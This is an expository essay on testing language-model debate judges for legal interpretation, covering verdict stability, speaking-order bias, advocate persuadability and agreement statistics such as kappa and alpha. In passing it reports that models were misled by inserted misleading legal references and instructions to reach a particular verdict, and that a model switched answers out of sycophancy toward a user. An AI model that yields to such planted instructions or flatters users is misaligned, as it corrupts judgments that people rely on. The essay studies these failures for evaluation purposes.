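Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, put 100 questions of textual interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries over a period of months, Harvard Law School reported. Answers to the same question changed over time, and adding the irrelevant statement that red is the best colour in the world affected whether a model called a tomato a vegetable. The school's report gives no rates for these changes. Because answers can change over time, evaluators have a reason to record the exact model version and to repeat some runs at the end of a long study, in case the provider has changed the model.

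### Stability by choice of settings

An evaluator can make a judge's verdicts more stable without improving the judge. Fixing the model, temperature, random seed and exact prompt may produce 20 identical verdicts, but different, equally reasonable choices might have produced 20 verdicts for the other side.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue against using models to interpret law, largely because of this problem. They distinguish a "reliability gap" from an "epistemic gap", which are roughly problems of reliability and validity. They argue that arbitrary choices of settings can close the reliability gap, but that each choice widens the epistemic gap because nobody has explained why those settings should reveal what the text means. They also reran Arbel and Hoffman's case studies and found that the results depended on the model, the prompt and details of the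 set-up.

In *United States v. Deleon*, Judge Newsom, who had earlier asked chatbots about landscaping in *Snell*, asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The wording of the answers varied, but he saw a "common core" in them. He was right to repeat the question, and using three models was better than using one. But he worded the question the same way each time, so the common core might partly reflect his phrasing. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare a single improvised query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

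The sensible remedy is to vary the arbitrary choices and report how much the results differ. In the invented study, the evaluator could write five versions of the instructions before the first run and assign one at random to each new debate.

### Results from newer models

Most of these results come from old models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 date from 2024, and GPT-4 from 2023. The other models in *Prompting from the bench* have at most 70 billion parameters, and most had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. None of these rates should be used to estimate the rate for a current model.

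Newer models seem much steadier when a question has a clear answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission exam, whether it was given no special prompt, an expert persona or a restricted answer format. GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores each stayed within two percentage points in every comparison.

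Similar scores under two prompts guarantee stable verdicts only when the scores are near the top of the scale. If a model gets 98.8% right under one prompt and 98.6% under another, at most 2.6% of the questions can have changed between right and wrong. But a model that agrees with the courts half the time under both prompts could have reversed every verdict. So on contested questions, the evaluator has to compare verdicts question by question.

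In the most relevant newer study, a follow-up to *Prompting from the bench*, Petersen and colleagues collected new human answers on similar insurance disputes. *Prompting from the bench* reports that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording in that study when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not track people's answers well. The worst instability may therefore be disappearing. As it does, a stable verdict may become less informative, because nearly every judge will pass the test.

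### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the legal meaning

A paraphrase test is fair only if the new wording leaves the legal question unchanged, so the disputed text must stay exactly as it was. If the evaluator changes "Insured performs landscaping" to "Insured performs gardening", a judge who switches to "not covered" has read the policy correctly.

Rewriting the question can change it too. These three look interchangeable:

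- Does the policy cover the trampoline job?
- Would an ordinary speaker call the trampoline job landscaping?
- Is "landscaping" the best description of the trampoline job?

A lawyer could answer yes to the question about the policy and no to the one about ordinary speech, reasoning that the term is ambiguous and that ambiguity counts against the insurer. A yes to the question about the best description is harder to justify than a yes to either of the others, because a job can be landscaping and also something else.

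Rewording the facts requires similar care. "Snell dug a pit" and "Snell excavated part of the garden" are probably equivalent, but "Snell improved the garden" adds a purpose that supports one side.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase facts from human rights cases and then checked by hand that the meaning had stayed the same. For contested questions the check should be stricter, and the people doing it need legal training:

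1. A writer marks the text that must not change, then rewrites only the rest.
2. Two lawyers separately compare the versions, looking for changes in the facts, the dates, the burden of proof, the purpose of the work and words such as "may" and "must".
3. Each lawyer tries to write one argument that works better under the new version than under the old one. If either succeeds, the evaluator drops the paraphrase.
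4. The evaluator fixes the final list before seeing any verdicts.

Without a fixed list of paraphrases, an evaluator will look harder for faults in a paraphrase that flips the verdict than in one that doesn't. The evaluator would then discard more of the paraphrases that flip the verdict, making the judge look more stable than it is.

It also helps to ask the judge to answer "covered" or "not covered" instead of "yes" or "no". If the question is "Is Snell not covered?", "no" could mean that he is covered or that he is not, and a flip may show only that the judge misread the question. Where money allows, the evaluator can give some lawyers the original and others the paraphrase. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the paraphrase has probably changed something that matters.

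### Changes that ought to move the verdict

The judge who always says "not covered" passes every test so far. To catch it, the evaluator needs changes that should affect the answer.

Fluri and colleagues propose a general method for tasks without an answer key. The evaluator finds two inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong. To test bail decisions, the researchers took the records of 1,560 suspects, created ten altered versions of each with a clearly better or clearly worse criminal record, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each suspect should get bail. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was made worse.

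The trampoline packet allows similar changes:

| Change | What the verdict should be |
|---|---|
| The policy adds "including the installation of play equipment" | "Covered" |
| The policy adds "but not the installation of play equipment" | "Not covered" |
| The family has a different surname | The same as before |

Let r be the share of runs on the changed policies in which the judge gives the required verdict. A judge who always says "not covered" has a stability of 100%, but if half the changes require "covered" and half require "not covered", r is only 50%. A good judge should score high on both stability and r. The test should count correct verdicts rather than changed ones, because a judge who already said "covered" has no reason to change the verdict when the policy becomes more generous.

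A changed policy gives the evaluator an answer key, but for a much easier question than the original. A judge could notice an explicit mention of play equipment every time and still handle the contested version badly. The evaluator would learn more from subtler changes, but lawyers may disagree about which side they help. Suppose Snell also planted a hedge around the trampoline. That seems to make the job more like landscaping, but the insurer's lawyer could reply that the hedge was the landscaping and the trampoline was a separate job. The evaluator should use a change like this only if both sides' lawyers agree on whom it helps.

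*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of test on Chinese criminal law, measuring how often a model's answer stays the same after an irrelevant change and how often it changes after a relevant one. GPT-5.2 changed its list of applicable statutes in 74% of cases where the facts had changed in a way that mattered, but it kept the same list in only 5.7% of cases where the change was irrelevant. The second test was harder than ordinary paraphrasing because the added material included misleading legal references and instructions to reach a particular verdict. A list of statutes can also change in many more ways than a two-way answer. The paper also presents its own system, which kept its list in 26% of cases. By the paper's count, the misleading material succeeded against GPT-5.2 in about 56% of cases, so a model can respond to relevant facts fairly often and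 still be easy to mislead.

False authority is an especially important distraction in law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU law affects another, such as by repealing it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the real documents in front of it. When the researchers altered the documents, for example by changing dates or the scope of a rule, its accuracy fell to 14.0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This happened even though the prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material. Larger models were not more resistant. GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% with the altered documents, while the much smaller Qwen-3 8B scored 20.3%.

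Unlike the trampoline dispute, these questions have an answer key. Whether the models behaved badly depends on their task. A debate judge who has to decide from the packet should follow a statute in it even if the evaluator has altered that statute. But the judge should ignore a debater's misquotation of a statute that the packet reproduces correctly. The evaluator can test this by inserting a false quotation into a finished transcript and having it judged again. Rerunning the debate from that point would also show whether the opposing debater catches the error, which is one of the main purposes of debate.

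### When the question really is close

Defenders of an unstable judge can argue that the question is uncertain enough to justify varying answers, and that answering "covered" 100 times out of 100 would obscure real doubt.

There is some evidence that models give inconsistent answers when a legal question is close. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same considerations differently. In one free speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, a vague standard that leaves room for either view. Fluri and colleagues found that paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact in a human rights case changed their model's prediction only when the prediction was already close to 50%.

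But the models were mostly unstable on different questions, which suggests that the instability usually doesn't come from the law being close. The correlations between their stability scores ran from 0.12 to 0.18. Some questions do seem harder for every model, since all three were unstable on 24 of the 500 appellate questions, compared with about 11.5 expected by chance. The human rights model also became far less stable when the researchers paraphrased the fact it weighted most heavily. Half of its predictions of no violation flipped, compared with only 7% of its predictions of a violation.

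An evaluator can look for that kind of one-sidedness. If the questions are close and nothing else is wrong, rewording might flip individual verdicts, but no wording should favour one answer across the whole set. Closeness can't explain the result in *Prompting from the bench*, where one version of Llama-70B changed its share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points when it was asked whether it agreed that the person was not covered, rather than whether it agreed that the person was.

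The judge's stated confidence is also useful. Suppose that over 20 runs the judge answers "covered" 12 times and "not covered" eight times. If it says it is about 60% sure each time it answers "covered", and only slightly favors "not covered" the other times, its confidence is consistent with the split. If it says it is 95% sure in all 20 runs, its confidence doesn't reflect how close the question is, and anyone who reads only one verdict will be misled.

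An arbitrary verdict is unacceptable to the losing side even when the case really is close. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a hard child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench.

Taking the majority verdict over many runs makes the result more repeatable. If the judge returns "covered" in 60% of runs, the majority of 21 runs will be "covered" about 83% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs about 98% of the time. But taking a majority doesn't reduce the judge's uncertainty or the policy's ambiguity, so an evaluator who reports the majority verdict should also report the 60–40 split.

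## Changing the order of argument and the advocates

In a debate, unlike in a plain question to a model, one side speaks first, each debater argues for one answer, and one debater may argue better than the other. None of this affects what Snell's policy means, so the evaluator can change these features and see whether the verdict changes.

| What the evaluator changes | What a changed verdict may reveal |
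|---|---|
| Which side speaks first | The judge favours a position in the transcript, or the second speaker gains by replying last |
| Which answer the question lists first | The judge favours the first or the last option |
| Which debater argues which side | One debater persuades the judge whichever answer it defends |
| How able the debaters are | The verdict depends on who argues as well as on the policy and the facts |

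It is best to vary the order of the answers in the question separately from the order of the speakers. If the question asks "covered or not covered?" and the debater for "covered" also speaks first, running all four combinations will show which order mattered, but reversing both at once won't.

Exchanging sides is essential when the debaters are different models, because some answers are easier to defend. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), each debater therefore argues both sides, and its win rate is the average of the two. The verdict depended on the answer if "covered" wins both before and after the exchange, and on the debater if the same debater wins both times. The debaters in the invented study are copies of one model, so exchanging their sides only repeats the debate.

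### Judging each debate in both orders

In the invented study, both debaters write at the same time in each round, so neither sees the other's latest argument before finishing its own. The evaluator can therefore swap the two texts within every round and show the judge the same debate in the opposite order.

The evaluator does this for all 200 questions. The verdict stays the same on 170 and changes on 30. When the verdict changes, the same speaking position has won both times. That position is second on 24 questions and first on six.

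Some of these changes come from random variation. When the judge reread identical transcripts, its average stability was 96%, so two readings would disagree on 4% to 8% of questions, or 8 to 15 of the 200. The lower figure applies if a few questions cause all the instability, and the higher one if the instability is spread evenly across questions.

Thirty changes is more than that, but their direction is better evidence of bias. If speaking order had no effect, each change would be as likely to favour the first speaker as the second. The chance of the second speaker winning at least 24 of the 30 would be

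P = [C(30,24) + C(30,25) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0007

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 30. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in favour of the first speaker gives p ≈ 0.001. Statisticians call this a sign test. Noise alone would very rarely produce a four-to-one split, so the judge is biased towards the second speaker. If noise produced about six changes in each direction, the bias accounts for the other 18, or 9% of the questions.

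An evaluator who pooled all 400 verdicts could miss this effect. The second speaker won 218 of them, or 54.5%, and a test that treats the verdicts as independent gives p ≈ 0.08. Each of the 170 unchanged questions adds one win for the first speaker and one for the second, which pulls the second speaker's share toward 50%.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports the same kind of test on two models that compared pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance (p = 0.458). An evaluator who changes the judge therefore has to repeat the test. Both models also showed significant position effects on 24 of the 29 questions, so strong effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

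A common remedy is to judge every debate in both orders and average the verdicts. This gives neither answer an overall advantage from its position, but the 24 questions that the second speaker won twice come out as 50–50, as would a question on which the judge found the arguments evenly balanced. Someone reading the averages might conclude that the policy was ambiguous when the judge had decided by speaking order. The evaluator should report all three counts (170, 24 and six) as well as the average.

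Averaging verdicts over both speaking orders doesn't remove the judge's bias. If someone later uses the judge to decide a debate run in only one order, the full bias affects the verdict, and a developer who trains debaters on such verdicts will reward some of them for speaking second.

Judging in both orders also doubles the number of readings. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) studies whether a model's internal activations during the first reading can predict whether its preference will flip, which might make some second readings unnecessary.

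### Replying last and arguing against one's own view

In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's argument before replying in the same round, so it gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word. To test the other order, the evaluator must run a new debate, because swapping the existing texts would put replies before the arguments they answer.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared sequential and simultaneous debates on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another in pairs, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In the sequential debates, the second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings,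 all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from replying last and how much from the judge preferring whatever it read second.

Evaluators can't assume the second speaker always benefits. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports an advantage for speaking first, though in a different procedure, where models discuss a question one after another and the majority decides. Rahman and colleagues used models to judge debates on factual claims. Whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first affected GPT-4o's judgments more than those of a much smaller Qwen model.

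Carro and colleagues also tested whether debaters argue better for their prior views. Before the debates, they asked each model every question five times and treated its most frequent answer as its prior view. They started with 300 questions and dropped any question where paraphrasing changed any model's answer. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their prior view. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against that model's prior view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

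Carro and colleagues say the persuasion result supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that most people would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. A model that argues for its own view on such a question usually has the easier side, and the judge may already agree with it. The judge's verdicts on a question were about 85% consistent in both kinds of debate. Carro and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge's prior beliefs, but they did not measure those beliefs separately.

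This matters for the invented study too, because two copies of one model will usually favour the same answer. One copy therefore argues against its own view in nearly every debate, and its side may lose for that reason. The evaluator should record the model's answer before assigning sides. If the verdicts nearly always match that answer, it would be worth repeating some debates with two models that disagree.

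Carro and colleagues say their design "prevents us from evaluating judge accuracy", since subjective questions have no answer key. Their results can show that speaking order influenced the verdicts, but not which verdicts were wrong.

### Two measures of consistency

When a question has more than two answers, a judge can also contradict itself across comparisons. Suppose lawyers propose three readings of "landscaping": planting, any work that beautifies land, and any visible change to land. If the judge prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, it has no coherent ranking.

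*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that need no answer key. The judge compares every pair of answers to a question twice, once in each order, and may declare a tie.

Intra-pair instability, or IPI, is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree:

IPI = pairs with conflicting verdicts / all pairs

Each question in the invented study has only one pair, so its IPI is 1 if the verdict changes with the order and 0 if it doesn't. The verdict changes on 30 of the 200 questions, so the average IPI is 0.15.

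Weak total order violation, or TOV, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Changing the verdict on one pair would resolve the cycle of three readings above, but this counts as two changes because the judge gives a verdict on that pair in both orders.

Feng and colleagues applied both measures to 13 models on 650 general questions, with six answers to each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were closer in quality. Lower scores are better.

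| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| 20 graduate students, on a sample of 50 questions | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent model on both sets, but it gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs. The students' scores aren't directly comparable, because different students judged the two orders, so the scores reflect disagreement between people as well as sensitivity to order.

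TOV partly repeats what IPI measures, because a pair with conflicting verdicts always needs at least one change. With 15 pairs per question, TOV is therefore at least 15 times IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, that minimum is 3.75 out of a total of 4.08, so most of its incoherence was sensitivity to order, which IPI had already counted.

Consistent models also tended to be more accurate. On 599 questions with an answer key, the 13 models' error rates correlated closely with their IPI (a rank correlation of 0.89) and their TOV (0.88). But this doesn't establish that consistent models are more accurate on contested legal questions. A judge who always preferred the longer argument would score zero, the best possible score, on both measures.

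Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were changing their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and reused them, IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. A legal evaluator could likewise have the judge write its criteria before it reads the debate. But the judge might then commit to a disputed method, such as putting ordinary meaning above purpose, and ignore good arguments against it.

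### Stronger and weaker advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much a legal verdict depends on who argues the case. They used 15 split appellate decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The US cases came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection, and Suttle and Lillis had o1 summarise the others in the same way.

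GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. For each side of every case, each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words when given only the facts and the legal question, and five more when also given a summary of the arguments from the real case. This produced 1,200 arguments in total.

In each trial, a judge read the facts, the question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided as a court in the relevant country would. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials with 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The advocates did not answer each other, so each trial resembles a single-round debate. A longer debate would give the stronger advocate more chances to expose the weaker one's mistakes, and might make the difference in ability matter more.

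Since each advocate argued for either side at random, a judge who paid no attention to the arguments would choose each advocate about half the time. The measure of persuadability for two advocates is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are their wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, p₂ is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5.

Judges' average persuadability across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time. Every judge's result was statistically significant. However, the averages are slightly inflated because any imbalance counts as persuasion, even if it is due to chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge who tossed a coin would average about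 0.04.

Low persuadability can mean that a judge has a firm view of the case or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to separate these possibilities. First, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Second, they asked each judge to decide without any arguments, then gave it an unopposed GPT-5.1 argument for the side it had not chosen, a setup similar to consultancy.

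| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, most uneven pairing | Result changes when the order is reversed | Result changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano's verdict changed in most trials when the order of argument was reversed, and it agreed with most one-sided arguments. It looks the hardest to persuade in the first column probably because it could not compare two arguments. The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 changed much less in the reversed-order and one-sided tests, so these models do seem to have had views of their own. But when the prompt also included Claude's own earlier answer, followed by a user's argument against it, Claude changed its answer in 55% of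 trials rather than 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Across all 20 set-ups, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of results. Suttle and Lillis found a significant lean towards one position in eight set-ups, three towards the first party and five towards the second. They tested the pooled verdicts from both orders, the method that understated the bias in the invented study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget was not among the eight (p = 0.057). But the published proportions imply that 21 of its 116 results changed and the second party won both times in 18 of them. A sign test on those 21 gives p ≈ 0.0015.

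Results can change between runs even when the order of argument stays the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger thinking budget changed 11% of its results when the order changed. When the same model decided cases repeatedly with no arguments, it gave its most common answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two identical runs would disagree 8% to 15% of the time, so the 11% is no evidence that order mattered. A better comparison would repeat each trial with the same arguments in the same order.

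### When a better advocate should win

A better advocate should sometimes win. Suppose a weak debater arguing for "covered" quotes only a dictionary, and its stronger replacement also cites the rule that ambiguity counts against the insurer. A judge who changes its verdict to "covered" has responded to a relevant reason. Debate would be useless if the judge never did this. Suttle and Lillis say that a judge must be "persuadable, but not unduly so", and they don't claim to know the right amount. They argue that whether their judges were too easily persuaded is ultimately a political question about what people expect from a justice system, especially for those who can't argue well for themselves.

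Without an answer key, the evaluator can still ask whether the judge responded to the content of the arguments or to their delivery. Content means the points a debater makes, including the facts, authorities and reasoning, while delivery means how the debater presents them, including fluency, tone and confidence. Responding to content may improve the verdict. Delivery alone gives the judge no new reason to change its mind, and a judge who responds to it favours whoever can afford the better advocate.

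Suttle and Lillis tested whether content matters by having an advocate that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case debate a version of itself that had not. The version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, which covered two advocates and four judges. Its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest was significant by itself. Content therefore seems to matter, but the experiment doesn't show how much of an able advocate's advantage comes from delivery.

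Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one in each. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. Neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently did. Something about GPT-4o's arguments may have counted against them with the judge models but not with the graduates. This is weak evidence, however, because the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

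Delivery can affect people as well as models. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of 369 people that changing how a debater argued, while keeping the underlying evidence the same, shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) kept the facts of criminal cases fixed and varied the emotional appeal of the defendant's statement to simulated jurors. Emotional appeals could backfire, possibly because the jurors took them as a sign of guilt.

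To separate content from delivery in a legal debate, the evaluator can keep the points and standardise the prose:

1. A lawyer lists every point that each debater makes.
2. A third model rewrites both debaters' texts in the same plain style, at a similar length, without adding or dropping a point.
3. Two other lawyers check the new versions against the lists.
4. The judge reads the rewritten debate with no memory of the original.

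In the invented study, the evaluator replaces one debater with a weaker model and holds two new debates on each question. The stronger debater argues each side once and speaks first on half the questions. The same answer wins both debates on 154 questions, so each debater wins once. The stronger debater wins both on 42 questions, and the weaker one wins both on four. The stronger debater therefore wins 154 + 84 = 238 of the 400 debates, or 59.5%. After the rewriting, the same answer wins both debates on 163 questions, the stronger debater on 28 and the weaker one on nine, so the stronger debater's win rate falls to 54.75%. Its lead over an even split falls from 9.5 percentage points to 4.75, so about half of its advantage came from delivery.

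The opposite test keeps the style and removes a point. If the judge's verdict is "covered" just as often when the debater no longer mentions the rule against insurers, that point probably didn't affect the verdict. The judge may also apply the rule without being reminded of it, so the evaluator should first check how the judge's answers treat the rule in the judge-alone condition.

The line between content and delivery isn't always clear. Explaining exactly why an earlier case resembles Snell's is partly good writing, but it is also a step in the argument that a weaker debater may have left out. The rewriting model changes the content if it adds that step for the weaker debater, but if it omits the step from both arguments, it removes some of what made the stronger one better.

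A judge can respond to the content of an argument and still respond badly. An able debater can change the judge's verdict by raising a new but irrelevant point, or by citing a real case that doesn't support its claim. The evaluator can ask lawyers whether the point deserved any weight, though on a contested question they may disagree about that too.

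## Measuring agreement among judges

Every test so far has examined one debate judge at a time. A judge could pass all of them and still understand "landscaping" in a way that no other judge does. To detect this, the evaluator has to give the same debates to several judges.

### Collecting the verdicts

All the judges should read the same transcripts. If each judge reads a different debate, the evaluator can't tell whether their decisions differ because of the judges or because of the debates. Each judge should decide alone, and the evaluator should store the full response before any judge learns what another decided.

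Judges who work separately can still agree because they share a bias. Suppose two judges both favour whoever speaks last, and both read a transcript in which the debater for "not covered" speaks last. Their verdicts match only because of the speaking order. If the evaluator randomly assigns each judge one of the two speaking orders, this bias will often make them disagree instead.

Models from different developers make better second judges than another copy of the same model, because comparing two copies mostly repeats the re-judging test. People are worth including too, but each person can read only a limited number of debates. Different people will therefore usually decide different questions, which affects the choice of agreement measure.

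### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high even when the judges pay no attention to the debates. Two judges who each say "not covered" 90% of the time, at random, will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed share of matching verdicts. If judge A says "covered" on a share a of the questions and judge B on a share b, and nothing else connects their verdicts, the expected share of matches is

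p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The judges have beaten chance by p_o − p_e, and the most they could have beaten it by is 1 − p_e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two judges decide two sets of 100 insurance disputes and agree on 94 disputes in each set:

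| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "not covered" | 93 | 47 |
| Both say "covered" | 1 | 47 |
| Only judge A says "covered" | 3 | 3 |
| Only judge B says "covered" | 3 | 3 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Expected agreement, p_e | 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.923 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |

In the first set each judge says "covered" only four times, so the judges would agree 92% of the time by chance, which leaves little room for improvement. In the second set they would agree 50% of the time by chance. The same six disagreements therefore lower kappa far more in the first set. This is the prevalence problem, in which kappa can be low although the judges almost always agree, because one answer is much more common than the other.

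### A kappa of 0.14 with 97% agreement

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real data in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. They had GPT-5.4 assess free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which uses a four-step test for such cases. Three senior law students then checked whether each step appeared in the model's answers. The students agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.14. Raina and colleagues call the low figure an artefact, because nearly every step was present, which made chance agreement very high.

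That explanation is right about the arithmetic, but the low kappa is still a good reason to worry about using these ratings to find missing steps. The published figures imply that the students marked a step as missing in only 13 of their 720 ratings, and that no step was marked as missing by all three. They hardly agreed at all about which steps were missing, though they easily agreed that steps were present.

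In the first set of disputes, the two judges agree that the policy covers the claim in only one case, and in six others just one of them thinks it does. The 94% agreement rate is therefore misleading if the evaluator cares about the unusual cases in which the insurer has to pay.

When one answer is rare, a single verdict can also change kappa a lot. If judge B had joined judge A in saying "covered" on one more dispute in the first set, kappa would have risen from 0.22 to 0.42. An evaluator should therefore publish the four counts along with kappa, and can also calculate agreement separately for each answer. In the first set, two of the judges' eight combined "covered" verdicts matched (25%), as did 186 of their 192 "not covered" verdicts (97%). In the second set, agreement was 94% for both answers.

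### More judges, gaps and graded answers

Cohen's kappa works for two judges who both decide every question. Fleiss' kappa allows more judges but needs the same number of verdicts on each question. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction, and it can also handle probabilities and ratings. It compares two kinds of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same question, and D_e is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool. With two possible answers, a pair of verdicts counts as 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. In the first set of disputes, eight of the 200 verdicts are "covered", so two verdicts drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 8 × 192 / (200 × 199), or 7.7%. The judges differed on 6% of disputes, so alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.077, or 0.22, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

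When five people decide one question and two decide another, alpha uses the pairs of verdicts available for each. A question with a single verdict has no pairs, so it doesn't affect the result. If the verdicts are probabilities, the evaluator can score each pair by the squared difference between the two figures instead of 0 or 1, so that 55% against 60% barely counts as a disagreement and 10% against 90% counts heavily. The evaluator has to report which scoring rule they used, because it can change the result a lot.

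Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the measure, regards an alpha of at least 0.80 as sufficient and one between 0.667 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. These cut-offs are conventions, and they are demanding for a contested question, where a low alpha may mean only that the question is as hard as the evaluator intended.

### How far legal experts agree

Together, the following studies give a rough scale of how well people with legal training do on legal tasks. Most of the raters were law students, and none of the studies asked anyone to judge a debate.

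In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms. Five law students scored each simplified version from 1 to 10 on how well it kept the legal meaning, rated how easy it was to read, and identified the kind of clause. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, by Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), law students marked the types of argument in 272 decisions of two Czech supreme courts. They worked in two batches, so each type of argument has two alphas, one for each batch. They also labelled each decision as a whole as formalistic (tied closely to the wording of rules) or not. In *GREEKBARBENCH*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) had two practising lawyers grade models' answers to questions from the Greek bar exam.

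| Task | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Score how well a simplified clause keeps its legal meaning (1 to 10) | Beauchemin and colleagues | α = 0.10 |
| Rate how easy it is to read (four levels) | Beauchemin and colleagues | α = 0.18 |
| Identify the kind of clause (18 kinds) | Beauchemin and colleagues | α = 0.55 |
| Spot an argument from the wording | Koref and colleagues | α = 0.54, then 0.28 |
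| Spot an argument from the legal system as a whole | Koref and colleagues | α = 0.35, then 0.42 |
| Spot an argument from purpose | Koref and colleagues | α = 0.63, then 0.65 |
| Spot an argument from the law's history | Koref and colleagues | α = 0.68, then 0.80 |
| Label the whole decision (two labels) | Koref and colleagues | κ = 0.65 |
| Grade a bar exam answer (1 to 10) | Chlapanis and colleagues | α = 0.74 |

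The bar exam graders had a model answer, so they were largely checking whether each response contained its points. The Czech coders also agreed very well (0.90 to 0.95) on where a court cited earlier cases or legal commentary, since citations are visible in the text. They agreed much less on whether a court was arguing from the wording of a statute. More practice, better definitions, extra examples and flowcharts improved agreement only modestly. Koref and colleagues found that most of the disagreements were reasonable and attribute them to the concepts, which legal theorists define in the abstract and which don't fit real decisions neatly.

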